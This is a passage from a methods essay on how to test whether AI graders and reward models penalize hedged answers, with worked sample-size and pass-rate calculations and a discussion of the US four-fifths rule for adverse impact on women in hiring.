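A natural rate has to come from texts of the same kind. 13.6 hedges is unusually many for a machine-learning paper but would be fewer than normal in a job interview, where the study cited by Kharchenko and colleagues found 20 to 22. Rates also change over time. *Changing Times; Changing Texts* (Hyland, 2023) compared 360 papers from 1965, 1985 and 2015. Over those 50 years, hedging fell by 36% in applied linguistics and 21% in sociology, but rose by 14% in biology and 8% in electrical engineering. In machine learning, *SciZoom* (2026) found that hedges in abstracts fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words after language models came into wide use. Research reviewed in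 *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* suggests that rates also differ between sections of a paper.

The natural rate of hedging and the rate in the pairs should also be measured with the same word list. *SciZoom* used a list of ten words, while *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a human-computer interaction conference, used one of 57, including common words such as "often", "usually" and "around".

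Short answers are hard to hedge at a natural rate. The database engineer's hedged answer has four hedges in 30 words, or 133 per 1,000, which is about six times the rate in real interviews and much too high for a test. At the natural rate, an answer needs about 45 words to contain one hedge.

The best design includes one version with no hedges, one with hedges at the natural rate, and one or two above it. If scores fall only at the highest level, the grader penalizes exaggerated hedging but may score ordinary speakers fairly. The effect at the natural rate will probably be small, so the tester will need more pairs to detect it.

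### Writing the two versions

The simplest way to produce many pairs is with a template, such as adding "I think" to the start of every answer. The wording is then identical apart from the hedge, but the result may sound unnatural, as with the rule-edited papers.

Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026), in *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, show how much this can distort a result. They inserted the names of racial groups into templates, producing sentences such as one that defines a "White cartoonist" as someone who draws cartoons. Most models misclassified positive or neutral sentences about White people as negative more often than they did such sentences about other groups. The researchers doubt that this reflects hostility and suspect that the models were reacting to unusual wording, because writers seldom mention that someone is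 White. If an "I think" appears in an unlikely place, a tester could similarly mistake a grader's reaction to unusual wording for bias.

When a language model rewrites an answer, the text usually becomes smoother, but the model also makes changes that nobody requested. It may correct spelling, tidy the formatting or make the tone more formal. Suppose an unpolished answer scores 3.0. A model adds hedges, which lowers the score by 0.4, but also tidies the grammar, which raises it by 0.6. The hedged version scores 3.2, so hedging appears to help.

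Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting twice. The model first turns the original into a hedged version, then turns that version back into an unhedged one. The tester ignores the original and compares the two rewrites:

hedging penalty = score of second rewrite (unhedged) − score of first rewrite (hedged)

In the example, the second rewrite has the better grammar and no hedges, so it scores 3.6. The penalty is 3.6 − 3.2 = 0.4, which is correct.

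The researchers tested the method on a case where they knew the right answer. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then measured how much the opening letter affected a reward model's score, which it shouldn't affect at all. One review full of typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant but also corrected the typos without being asked, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing those two versions would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the review again to begin with a vowel, the typos stayed corrected and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gave an estimated effect of zero. Across the experiment, the error from rewriting once grew as the researchers added more typos, while the estimate from rewriting twice stayed close to zero.

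Their proof that the method works relies on two assumptions. One is that the model's unrequested changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. Hedging could violate this, because a model told to sound tentative may make claims more general, and one told to sound direct may add specific details. The other is that the effects of different changes on the score simply add up. This would fail if, say, a grader tolerated hedges in a casual answer but penalized them in a polished one.

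Rewriting an answer twice can also change its content. In one of their examples, "my girlfriend" became "an ex-girlfriend" in the first rewrite and "my ex-girlfriend" in the second. Both versions say "ex-girlfriend", so the change doesn't bias the comparison. But if the first rewrite turned a correct technical answer into a wrong one, the pair would test how the grader treats hedges in wrong answers.

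Macharla Vasu and colleagues instead had Claude write a high-confidence and a low-confidence version of each paper, and compared the two. This has a similar benefit, because both versions show the effects of Claude's rewriting. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, gave the originals 5.29, the high-confidence versions 4.74 and the low-confidence versions 4.52. Comparing the originals with the low-confidence versions would have produced a penalty of 0.77, more than three times the 0.22 difference between the two rewrites.

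The rewriting lowered scores by 0.55 points even in the high-confidence versions. Added boosters probably didn't cause this, because removing them hardly changed Gemini's scores. A more likely cause is that the prompts told Claude to delete every reference to an appendix, so only a reviewer reading the original would see that the paper had proofs or extra experiments there.

The native-style and non-native-style versions are a better baseline than the originals because Claude rewrote them under the same rules and they contain close to the natural number of hedges. The high-confidence versions scored within about 0.1 of these baselines for every reviewer. The low-confidence versions scored lower than the non-native-style ones, by 0.1 for GPT-5.5 and up to 0.8 for GLM 4.7. The gap between high and low confidence therefore comes almost entirely from lower scores for the low-confidence versions,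 which suggests that reviewers penalize hedging rather than reward boosters.

### Checking the content

Automated checks can cover thousands of pairs, but some are too insensitive to be much use. Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared each rewrite with its original for overall meaning and vocabulary, on scales where 1 means identical. Every version scored at least 0.99 on both. Adding "may" to a sentence barely affects such measures, even when it changes the claim.

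They also used AlignScore, a model that estimates how far one text supports the statements in another. High-confidence versions scored 0.965 and low-confidence versions 0.895. The low-confidence versions matched the originals less closely, so the reviewers may not have been judging quite the same research. The lower score doesn't mean that 10.5% of the facts were wrong.

To find out how much of the gap came from the hedges, the researchers deleted hedges and boosters from the texts and ran AlignScore again. The low-confidence versions rose to 0.935 while the high-confidence ones stayed at 0.965, so the gap shrank from 0.070 to 0.030. They rightly take this as a sign that AlignScore is sensitive to hedges, but it doesn't show that the hedges were harmless. If "may" weakened a claim too much, deleting it would repair the claim before AlignScore could detect the problem. The remaining 0.030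 could come from hedging phrases missing from the word lists, such as "seeking to", or from other content changes.

Sorting the pairs by AlignScore would help show how much changes in content contribute to the penalty. If the penalty were just as large among the best-matched papers, those changes would be an unlikely explanation. If it were smaller, they would probably account for part of it. The researchers have promised to release the rewrites and reviews, which would let others try this.

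### Checking the style

The tester should count hedges and boosters in both versions to confirm that the rewriting worked. In the peer-review study, the counts confirmed a large difference in hedges but also showed a difference in boosters, which a test of hedging alone should avoid. The tester should also check that features meant to stay constant did so. In the study, the high-confidence and low-confidence versions had the same score for reading difficulty and nearly the same variety of vocabulary.

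Word lists alone can produce wrong hedge counts. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* acknowledges that its method counts hedges inside quotations as if they were the authors' own. Macharla Vasu and colleagues matched whole words from lists based on Ken Hyland's categories, but Hyland himself was more careful. In *Stance and engagement* (2005), he searched 240 research articles by computer, then examined every match in context, and a colleague independently checked a sample. Few testers could do this for 504 papers in several versions, but it is quite feasible for 100 short interview answers.

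A tester should also check whether rewriting has made specific claims general. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used double rewriting to test how AI graders respond to vagueness, among other features. In its example, an answer explaining that exercise reduces visceral fat became one listing broad benefits for weight, health and well-being. The graders favored vague answers considerably more often than people did. If a rewriter makes answers vaguer as well as more hedged, the extra marks for vagueness could hide a penalty for hedging.

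### Asking readers who don't know the purpose

The person who writes a pair is a poor judge of it, because they know what they intended each sentence to mean. Kharchenko and colleagues checked their own pairs and missed the differences in the printed samples.

Each independent reader should see only one version of each answer, since anyone who sees both will soon guess that the test is about hedging. Readers can list the speaker's recommendations, reasons and claimed skills. If the lists for the two versions differ, the pair needs revision. Readers should be asked what the answer claims, not how competent the speaker seems, because people may mark down hedged speech themselves. Separate readers can judge whether each answer sounds like something a person would say.

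More than one reader should check each version. If each has a 60% chance of noticing a fault, one reader will miss it 40% of the time, but three working independently will all miss it only about 6% of the time. The tester can check how attentive the readers are by deliberately removing a fact from one answer in a few pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues had three people judge each of 100 pairs per feature, so this amount of work is realistic. However, they asked people which answer they preferred. That is useful for comparing AI graders with people, but it doesn't establish that two answers have the same content.

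The tester should repair or discard faulty pairs before any grader scores them, so that the results can't influence which pairs stay in the test.

### Repairing one pair

The Python answers from the interview benchmark's prompt can be turned into a sound pair in a few steps.

| Unhedged version | Hedged version | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "I know how to use Python and SQL to analyze datasets." | "I'm fairly comfortable using Python and SQL to analyze datasets." | The hedged speaker claims less skill. |
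| "I know how to use Python and SQL to analyze datasets." | "I think I know how to use Python and SQL to analyze datasets." | The speaker seems unsure of their own abilities. |
| "I would analyze this dataset in Python, because it has too many rows for a spreadsheet." | "I think I would analyze this dataset in Python, because it might have too many rows for a spreadsheet." | "Might" suggests that the speaker hasn't checked the size. |
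| "I would analyze this dataset in Python, because it has too many rows for a spreadsheet." | "I think I would analyze this dataset in Python, because it has too many rows for a spreadsheet." | The content matches, but one hedge in 18 words is too many. |

The second attempt fails because people usually know whether they can use Python, so any hedge sounds like an admission of weak skill. The third replaces the claim about skill with a recommendation, so the interview question has to change too, perhaps to "How would you find total sales by region?"

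Adding the same text to the end of both versions fixes the last fault: "I would load it in chunks, remove duplicate orders, and add up the sales for each region. Then I would check the totals against the finance team's figures." The hedged answer now has one hedge in 46 words, or about 22 per 1,000 words, which matches the rate in real interviews. A filler version beginning "In practice I would analyze this dataset in Python" has the same length and no added hedge. All three versions are then ready for the independent readers.

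## Choosing how the grader scores the pairs

Even with well-matched pairs, the same grader can look fair in single scoring and biased in head-to-head comparison. It is safest to test the grader in the format it will use in practice. A tester who doesn't know that format should test both and report both sets of results.

### One grader, two results

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, ran both formats on the same answers. They took 320 short factual questions, each with a right answer and a wrong one, and put every answer into an assertive template and a hedged one, which used phrases like "I think" and "probably". Doing this in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mix of Hindi and English) produced 5,120 answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini was the only grader, and it was given the reference answer to each question.

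Datta and Baitalik first ran a pilot of 80 answers to five questions. In single scoring, GPT-4o-mini accepted 19 of the 20 correct assertive answers (95%) but only 12 of the 20 correct hedged ones (60%). This looks like a severe bias, but the samples are small. When the researchers read through the errors, they found that some of the Hindi templates were unnatural or ambiguous, so the grader could have misread them. They simplified the templates, added automatic checks and wrote the full set.

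The gap then vanished. GPT-4o-mini accepted 1,278 of 1,280 correct assertive answers (99.84%) and 1,279 of 1,280 correct hedged ones (99.92%). Seven of its ten total errors arose because the answer key counted "Luna" as a wrong name for the Moon. The researchers changed the templates and increased the number of questions at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the pilot's gap came from bad templates and how much from having only five questions.

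Head-to-head comparison gave very different results. GPT-4o-mini had to choose the more correct of two answers or declare a tie. Each row below covers 1,280 comparisons.

| The two answers | Assertive wins | Hedged wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged one correct, assertive one wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

### What a preference between equal answers shows

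GPT-4o-mini could call a tie, and did so for 89% of the pairs where both answers were wrong. It chose the assertive answer in 1,276 pairs where both answers were correct, so this preference is real and very consistent.

The count doesn't show how strong the preference is. A grader that internally scores the plain answer 4.01 and the hedged one 4.00 will pick the plain answer every time, and so will a grader that scores them 5 and 2. Comparing a hedged correct answer with an assertive wrong one shows more about the preference's strength. Assertiveness outweighed correctness in only 2 of 1,280 such comparisons, so Datta and Baitalik describe assertiveness as a tie-breaker.

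How much harm a tie-breaker does depends on how the grader is used. It would make no difference in a quiz where the grader marks each answer right or wrong. But it could decide who gets hired when an employer has one vacancy and several equally good candidates.

Datta and Baitalik also warn against reading the result as a general bias against hedging. A short assertive answer looks more like the reference answer, so a grader choosing the "more correct" of two right answers may pick the closer match. The preference might be weaker for longer answers graded without a reference.

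Other models also rarely call ties. Tripathi and colleagues gave four open models pairs of answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. The models called ties on 2% to 7% of the pairs when comparing the answers head to head, but gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when scoring them one at a time. Models pick some winners almost at random. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini gave two sets of answers average scores that did not differ significantly, yet both models picked winners head to head and often picked a different one when asked again.

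Single scoring can make the opposite mistake and hide a real difference. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) compared the formats on 7,000 pairs and found that single scoring produced ties in 59.8% of them, while head-to-head comparison produced ties in 3.9%. In 3,662 pairs, the single scores were tied although one answer was better. Head-to-head comparison picked a winner in nearly all of these and was right 78.5% of the time.

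Equal single scores are therefore weak evidence that a grader ignores hedges, especially if the scale is coarse. Datta and Baitalik used the coarsest scale possible, a verdict of correct or incorrect. A hedge could have somewhat lowered GPT-4o-mini's confidence that an answer was correct without changing any verdict.

### Why comparison gives style more weight

In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) explain the difference with the example of a job interview. An interviewer choosing between two research engineers may pick the more fluent speaker, even if the other has stronger technical skills. Psychologists have found that people comparing options often focus on superficial features instead of assessing each option fully. An interviewer who assesses each engineer alone isn't distracted by the contrast in fluency.

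The researchers tested this on 319 misleading pairs, in which one answer followed the instructions and the other looked good but didn't follow them. They also used 1,131 human judgements of ordinary pairs. The table shows how often two of their graders agreed with people on which answer was better.

| Grader | Misleading pairs, single | Misleading pairs, head-to-head | Ordinary pairs, single | Ordinary pairs, head-to-head |
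|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

Single scoring did better than head-to-head comparison when appearances were misleading, and worse otherwise. The graders often identified an answer's faults and still wrongly chose it. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong head-to-head verdicts, and in 64 the grader had correctly described the weaknesses of the answer it chose.

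They then had graders assess each answer separately in writing before comparing the two. This raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on misleading pairs from 68% to 78%, but lowered it on ordinary pairs from 67% to 64%. A developer who needs head-to-head verdicts could try this to reduce a grader's penalty for hedging, although none of these pairs tested hedging on its own.

Reliability is a good reason to use head-to-head verdicts. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) found that one grader comparing pairs could reach a reliability of 0.93, where 1 is perfect, with only 24 items. When the grader scored items one at a time, reliability leveled off between 0.60 and 0.80, however many it scored. But high reliability doesn't rule out bias, since a grader that prefers assertive answers 1,276 times out of 1,280 is also extremely reliable.

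### EMBER and the effect of stronger hedges

Single scoring doesn't always make a penalty disappear. In 2024, Dongryeol Lee and colleagues found large penalties in both formats with a benchmark called EMBER, which they describe in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*

For single scoring, Lee and colleagues took 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had given to factual questions. GPT-4o added a hedge to one copy of each answer and a booster to another, and people checked the results. The graders had the reference answer and could reply only "yes" or "no". For head-to-head comparison, they used 823 instructions, each with a correct and an incorrect response and no reference. Graders saw every pair in both orders and could not declare a tie.

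The first three columns of figures show how often each grader accepted GPT-4's correct answers. The last two show how often the grader picked the correct response over an unhedged wrong one.

| Grader | Plain | With booster | With hedge | Correct response plain | Correct response hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
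| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

The single scores for GPT-4 Turbo come from Lee and colleagues' detailed results, because their main table almost certainly has the columns for correct and incorrect answers swapped. They describe GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that often favored answers with hedges or boosters. With the columns corrected, it penalized hedges, as the other four graders did.

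In EMBER, the format that penalized hedging more depended on the grader. The drop from hedging was 19 percentage points in GPT-4o's single scores and 5 in its head-to-head choices, compared with 3 and 16.5 for Llama 3 70B. Unlike Datta and Baitalik's test, EMBER can't isolate the effect of the format, because its two tasks used different material and only single scoring came with a reference answer.

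Boosters also lowered acceptance, though usually by less, so a tester who compares hedged answers with boosted ones may underestimate the penalty for hedging relative to plain language. Hedging only the wrong answers would be even more misleading. When Lee and colleagues hedged the wrong response and left the correct one plain, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 77.0% to 94.1%, so its bias made it look like a better grader.

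The kind of hedge probably explains much of the contrast with Datta and Baitalik's single scores. EMBER's most common hedges include "I'm not sure", "I cannot say for certain" and "I cannot provide a definitive answer", and about 4% of its hedged answers use "I don't know". A strict grader might reasonably decide that someone who says "I don't know" hasn't answered the question. Another 7% use "seems unlikely", which can turn a claim into its opposite. EMBER's list of hedges doesn't include "I think" or "probably", so it is better evidence about open admissions of doubt than about the mild hedges that research has linked to gender.

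The penalty was large enough to reverse a ranking of two AI systems. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's responses to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses.

### People grading the same answers

Lee and colleagues also had nine people grade 100 of the factual answers. Three people graded the plain versions, three the boosted ones and three the hedged ones. Like the AI graders, they had the reference answer. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and boosted answers and 87.0% for hedged ones.

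The researchers conclude that people are not biased against hedges in this task. But with 300 judgements per version, the 0.3-point difference is uncertain by at least 5 points either way. That is precise enough to rule out a drop as large as GPT-4o's, which went from about 90% accuracy to 80% with hedges across all 2,000 answers, but not one as small as Llama 3 70B's drop of about one point on GPT-4's answers.

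The task also made hedges easy to ignore, because it involved checking answers against a key rather than judging how competent a speaker seemed. The professional interviewers in Parton's experiment rated hesitant, hedged speech as less competent. To find out whether an AI grader is harsher than people, the tester should give both the same answers, instructions and scale.

### Graders without an answer key

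Reward models score one answer at a time, usually without an answer key, and they penalize hedges heavily. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in *One Bias After Another*. They compared "The answer is..." with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..." On average, a correct answer beat a wrong one 22.6 percentage points less often when the correct answer was hedged.

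One of the five, Skywork-Llama-8B, led a major ranking of reward models at the time. On school mathematics questions, it scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, with a reference answer, made the equivalent mistake twice in 1,280 comparisons. Reward models have no answer key, and they also produce finely graded scores, which can show an effect that a yes-or-no verdict would miss.

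Fein and colleagues largely removed the penalty for hedging by finding a direction in each model's internal representations that separated hedged from direct answers, and subtracting it before the model calculated its score. The average penalties were then between −3.6 and 1.8 points, and accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at about 70%.

More capable general-purpose models also mark down hedges in single scoring when they have no reference answer, as the 2026 peer-review study showed. A test that supplies reference answers is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will grade essays or interviews without them.

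### Wording the prompt and choosing the scale

The test should use the grader's real prompt, because prompts and scales can change a grader's habits. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) show this in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* with ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. When the models judged answers to very hard questions against a key, they were right 96.5% of the time on average. The prompt rarely affected this accuracy, but it did affect which mistakes the models made. With a detailed prompt, the share of errors that consisted of accepting wrong answers fell by 28.9 percentage points.

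In a separate task, the models rated how toxic or how positive sentences were. Changing only the scale moved ratings by up to 0.93 points after conversion to a common 1-to-7 scale. Ratings on scales with finer steps, such as 0 to 100, agreed somewhat better with human ratings. A hedging test can tolerate a general shift in leniency, because the shift cancels out when the tester subtracts one version's mark from the other's. But if a lenient prompt pushes both versions to the top mark, the subtraction can't reveal a penalty for hedging.

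Whether a penalty is large also depends on the grading scale. A loss of 0.1 marks on a scale from 1 to 5 is equivalent to 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

Instructions meant to stop a grader from penalizing hedged answers need to be tested in the grading format the developer will use. Lee and colleagues tried two on Llama 3 70B. One warned the model that markers such as hedges "may be deceiving", and the other asked it to reason before giving its verdict. The table shows how many percentage points the model lost when the correct answer was hedged.

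| Prompt | Single scoring | Head-to-head |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.0 | 16.5 |
| With a warning | 4.3 | 14.2 |
| With reasoning first | 13.6 | 7.7 |

The researchers' claim that both methods made graders more robust holds for the head-to-head results, but in single scoring both methods made the penalty larger.

### Order, ties and repeated runs

Some graders favor whichever answer comes first. If the hedged version always came second, such a grader would appear to penalize hedging every time. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running every comparison in both orders and, if the preference flips, calling it a tie or asking a person to judge. In a hedging test, the unhedged version can score 1 if it wins in both orders, 0.5 if the verdict flips and 0 if it loses in both. Datta and Baitalik randomized the order instead, which balances the effect across many pairs but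 doesn't show which verdicts depended on the order.

Answer order matters less for the newest language models. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) found that 2026 language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed their verdicts when the answers swapped places. But the paper also tested eight typed decision models, which are cheaper graders that return a probability for each option instead of writing text, and all eight changed their verdicts. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The paper didn't test hedging, but a developer who switches to a cheaper grader should repeat any test of style.

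Graders should normally be allowed to call a tie, since two versions of the same answer may be equally good. But a grader told to use ties may overuse them. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) checks for this with pairs that share a correct final answer but differ in how well they support it. A hedging test could similarly include a few pairs in which one answer lacks a necessary step. If the grader calls those ties too, its ties on the hedged pairs are little evidence that it is unbiased about hedging.

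Repeated runs separate the effect of hedging from a grader's inconsistency. Lukassen and colleagues sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after an edit. If hedging changes 12% of verdicts and repetition alone changes 4%, the excess is 8 percentage points. They call a grader biased only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for this excess is above 5 points. Setting such a threshold in advance keeps a tester with thousands of pairs from reporting a trivial effect as bias.

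### Analyzing the differences and choosing the number of pairs

With single scores, the tester should subtract the hedged mark from the unhedged mark in each pair, then analyze those differences. This removes the variation between strong and weak answers, which would otherwise swamp a small penalty. The number of pairs needed is

pairs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the differences ÷ penalty)²

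where 1.96 corresponds to the usual threshold for significance and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the penalty. If the differences have a standard deviation of 1 mark, detecting a penalty of 0.1 takes 7.84 × (1 ÷ 0.1)², or about 784 pairs. A penalty of 0.2 would take 196. With 100 pairs, as in the interview benchmark, the smallest penalty that the test could reliably detect would be 0.28.

Ignoring the pairing would increase the number of answers needed. Suppose the marks for each version also have a standard deviation of 1, which implies a correlation of 0.5 between the two versions' marks. A test comparing a set of hedged answers with an unrelated set of plain ones would then need about 1,568 answers in each set to detect the same penalty of 0.1.

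The standard deviation may be much smaller than 1. If hedging lowers one answer in ten by a single mark and leaves the rest unchanged, the average penalty is still 0.1 but the standard deviation is only 0.3, and about 71 pairs are enough. A pilot can roughly estimate the standard deviation and can also expose bad templates, as Datta and Baitalik's did.

The same formula works for head-to-head comparison. An unbiased grader would choose each version half the time. Detecting a grader that chooses the unhedged answer 55% of the time also takes about 784 pairs, if there are no ties.

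Grading the same pairs again is a poor substitute for writing more. If 0.6 of a total variance of 1 comes from real differences between pairs and 0.4 from the grader's inconsistency, averaging five runs per pair cuts the second part to 0.08 and the total to 0.68. The test then needs about 533 pairs instead of 784, but 5,330 gradings instead of 1,568. The tester must also average the runs for each pair before the analysis, because counting them as separate pairs would make the result look more certain than it is.

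Translations of one question cause a similar problem. Datta and Baitalik's 1,280 comparisons of correct answers came from 320 questions, and a question that confuses the grader in Hindi may also confuse it in Hinglish. The tester should therefore treat all versions of a question as one unit when calculating a confidence interval.

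## Working out what a hedging penalty costs women

A grader that takes off two-thirds of a mark for hedging may still lower women's average score only slightly relative to men's. Men hedge too, so the gap comes only from women's extra hedges. With published figures for job interviews, it is about 0.02 marks on a five-point scale. This estimate depends on several assumptions, and changing some of them makes it a few times larger.

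### From a penalty to a group gap

The calculation multiplies two numbers:

group gap = penalty per hedge × difference in hedging rate

The penalty per hedge comes from the interview benchmark. The three hedged answers that Kharchenko and colleagues print together contain three hedges ("mainly", "I think" and "I try to") in 50 words, or 60 per 1,000 words. The confident versions have none. If the other answers are similar, the average penalty of 0.666 marks is equivalent to 0.666 ÷ 60 = 0.0111 marks for each hedge per 1,000 words.

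In the cited job interviews, women used 1.78 more hedges per 1,000 words than men. The gap is therefore 0.0111 × 1.78, or about 0.02 marks per answer, which adds up to one mark over 50 answers.

At the interview rates of 22.1 hedges per 1,000 words for women and 20.32 for men, the average woman would lose about 0.25 marks for hedging and the average man about 0.23. The loss varies far more between individuals. Someone who uses 40 hedges per 1,000 words would lose 0.44 marks, and someone who uses five would lose 0.06, whatever their gender. A penalty like this could be quite unfair to people who hedge a lot without producing much of a gap between women and men.

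### What would change the estimate

The table shows how the gap changes when one assumption changes and the rest stay the same.

| Assumption | Group gap in marks |
|---|---|
| Original estimate | 0.02 |
| "I try to" is not a hedge, so the answers have 40 hedges per 1,000 words | 0.03 |
| The grader is Llama 3.3, with a penalty of 1.30 | 0.04 |
| The grader penalizes only lexical verbs such as "I think" | 0.04 |
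| The grader penalizes only people who hedge more than a certain amount | up to 0.04 |
| Each hedge costs a woman 10% more than a man | 0.04 |
| Each hedge costs 0.666 marks, however long the answer (here 100 words) | 0.12 |

The lexical-verb row uses the larger gender difference for those verbs, 3.99 per 1,000 words. If the grader penalized only the other kinds of hedge, which men used more, men would lose about 0.02 marks more than women.

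The original estimate also assumes that the penalty grows linearly with hedging. The benchmark compared answers with no hedges to heavily hedged ones, and real candidates are somewhere in between. Suppose instead that the grader takes off nothing for hedging up to a threshold and the full 0.666 marks above it. The gap between women's and men's marks is largest when the threshold is midway between their average levels of hedging. With the effect size of 0.15 that Leaper and Robnett found for hedges, about 53% of women and 47% of men would be above that threshold, and the gap would be 6% of 0.666, or 0.04 marks. The gap would be smaller with a very high or very low threshold, because the penalty would apply to almost nobody or almost everybody.

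The largest figure in the table comes from counting hedges rather than measuring their density. Each printed answer has one hedge, so the benchmark can't show whether the graders react to the number of hedges or to their density. But a fixed penalty of 0.666 marks per hedge can't hold for long answers, because a woman hedging at the average rate would lose 4.4 marks in a 300-word answer, and the top and bottom of the scale are only four marks apart.

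Even a small bias is enough for unequal treatment to matter, because the bias applies to every hedge a woman uses, not just the extra 1.78. A grader has little opportunity to treat women differently if it can't tell who is speaking. When a model knows a person's gender, it may weigh the same facts differently. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) found no significant average effect of demographic indicators on a model's scores for freelancers' profiles, but the model penalized women less for charging too much and for gaps in experience.

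If hedges caused only half of the 0.666, and the other differences between the paired answers caused the rest, the original estimate would instead fall to 0.01.

### The same calculation in standard deviations

A small gap in average marks can matter more when an employer accepts only the highest scorers. To work out the effect on pass rates, the gap has to be in standard deviations:

group gap = *d* × *r*

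Here *d* is the effect size for hedging, and *r* is the strength of the correlation between hedging and marks, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (hedging alone determines the mark). If *r* is 0.3, a person who hedges one standard deviation more than average scores 0.3 standard deviations lower on average. Women hedge 0.15 standard deviations more than men (*d* = 0.15), so their marks would be 0.15 × 0.3, or 0.045, standard deviations lower on average.

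This works only if the correlation comes from the grader's reaction to hedges. If weaker candidates also hedge more, part of the correlation reflects what they know.

Assuming equal numbers of female and male applicants and marks that follow a bell curve, the pass rates are

women's pass rate = 1 − Φ(*c* + gap ÷ 2)

men's pass rate = 1 − Φ(*c* − gap ÷ 2)

where *c* is the pass mark in standard deviations above the overall average. For 20% of applicants to pass, *c* has to be about 0.84. With a gap of 0.045, 19.4% of women and 20.6% of men pass, so women's pass rate is 94% of men's.

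| Applicants who pass | Women / men, *r* = 0.3 | Women's rate as a share of men's | Women / men, *r* = 1 | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.1% / 50.9% | 96% | 47.0% / 53.0% | 89% |
| 20% | 19.4% / 20.6% | 94% | 17.9% / 22.1% | 81% |
| 5% | 4.8% / 5.2% | 91% | 4.2% / 5.8% | 73% |

The same gap in average scores has a larger relative effect when fewer people pass, because two bell curves with slightly different averages differ most, in proportion, at their extremes.

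The *r* of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the benchmark's figures suggest a lower value. If a difference of 1.78 hedges per 1,000 words is 0.15 standard deviations, one standard deviation is about 12 hedges. Each hedge lowers the mark by 0.0111, so 12 lower it by 0.13. If marks have a standard deviation of 1, *r* is 0.13. If 20% of applicants pass, women's pass rate would then be 97% of men's.

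Several gendered features acting together could have a much larger effect. Leaper and Robnett's effect sizes for hedges, tag questions, expressions of uncertainty and intensifiers add up to 1.09. If a grader penalized each with an *r* of 0.3, and people's use of one didn't depend on their use of the others, the gap between men's and women's scores would be 0.33 standard deviations. If 20% of applicants passed, women's pass rate would be 63% of men's.

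But features can also offset each other. In one of the courtroom experiments described earlier, students rated testimony with intensifiers above plain speech. If an AI grader rewarded intensifiers as strongly as it penalized the other three features, the gap would fall to 0.10 and the ratio would rise to 87%. A test of hedging alone can't show which of these cases is closer to the truth.

### The four-fifths guideline

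In the United States, a common standard for comparing pass rates is the four-fifths rule from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, federal agencies generally regard a group's selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact" (EEOC, 1978). An employer can still justify the selection procedure by showing that it is a valid measure for the job.

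With an *r* of 0.3, hedging leaves women's pass rate well above 80% of men's in all three rows of the table. Even if hedging alone determined the mark, women's pass rate would fall below 80% of men's only when very few applicants passed.

The 80% line is a rule of thumb. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers. If two of ten men and one of ten women advance, the ratio is 50%, but a single decision accounts for the difference.

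Under the guidelines, agencies should also start with the whole selection process. If it has no adverse impact overall, they usually won't examine its parts. An AI-graded interview that disadvantaged women could go unexamined if another stage favored them.

The rule's future is in doubt. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026) gave the Justice Department's view that the guidelines, though still in effect, are unlawful and unconstitutional. It objects mainly that they hold employers liable for unequal results without regard to likely intent, and so push employers to make decisions based on race. The federal personnel agency, OPM, has since removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations.

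The EEOC plans to rescind them too. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. The EEOC does not appear to have issued the final rule by early December 2026, and the law firm Ogletree points out that the agenda doesn't change the law.

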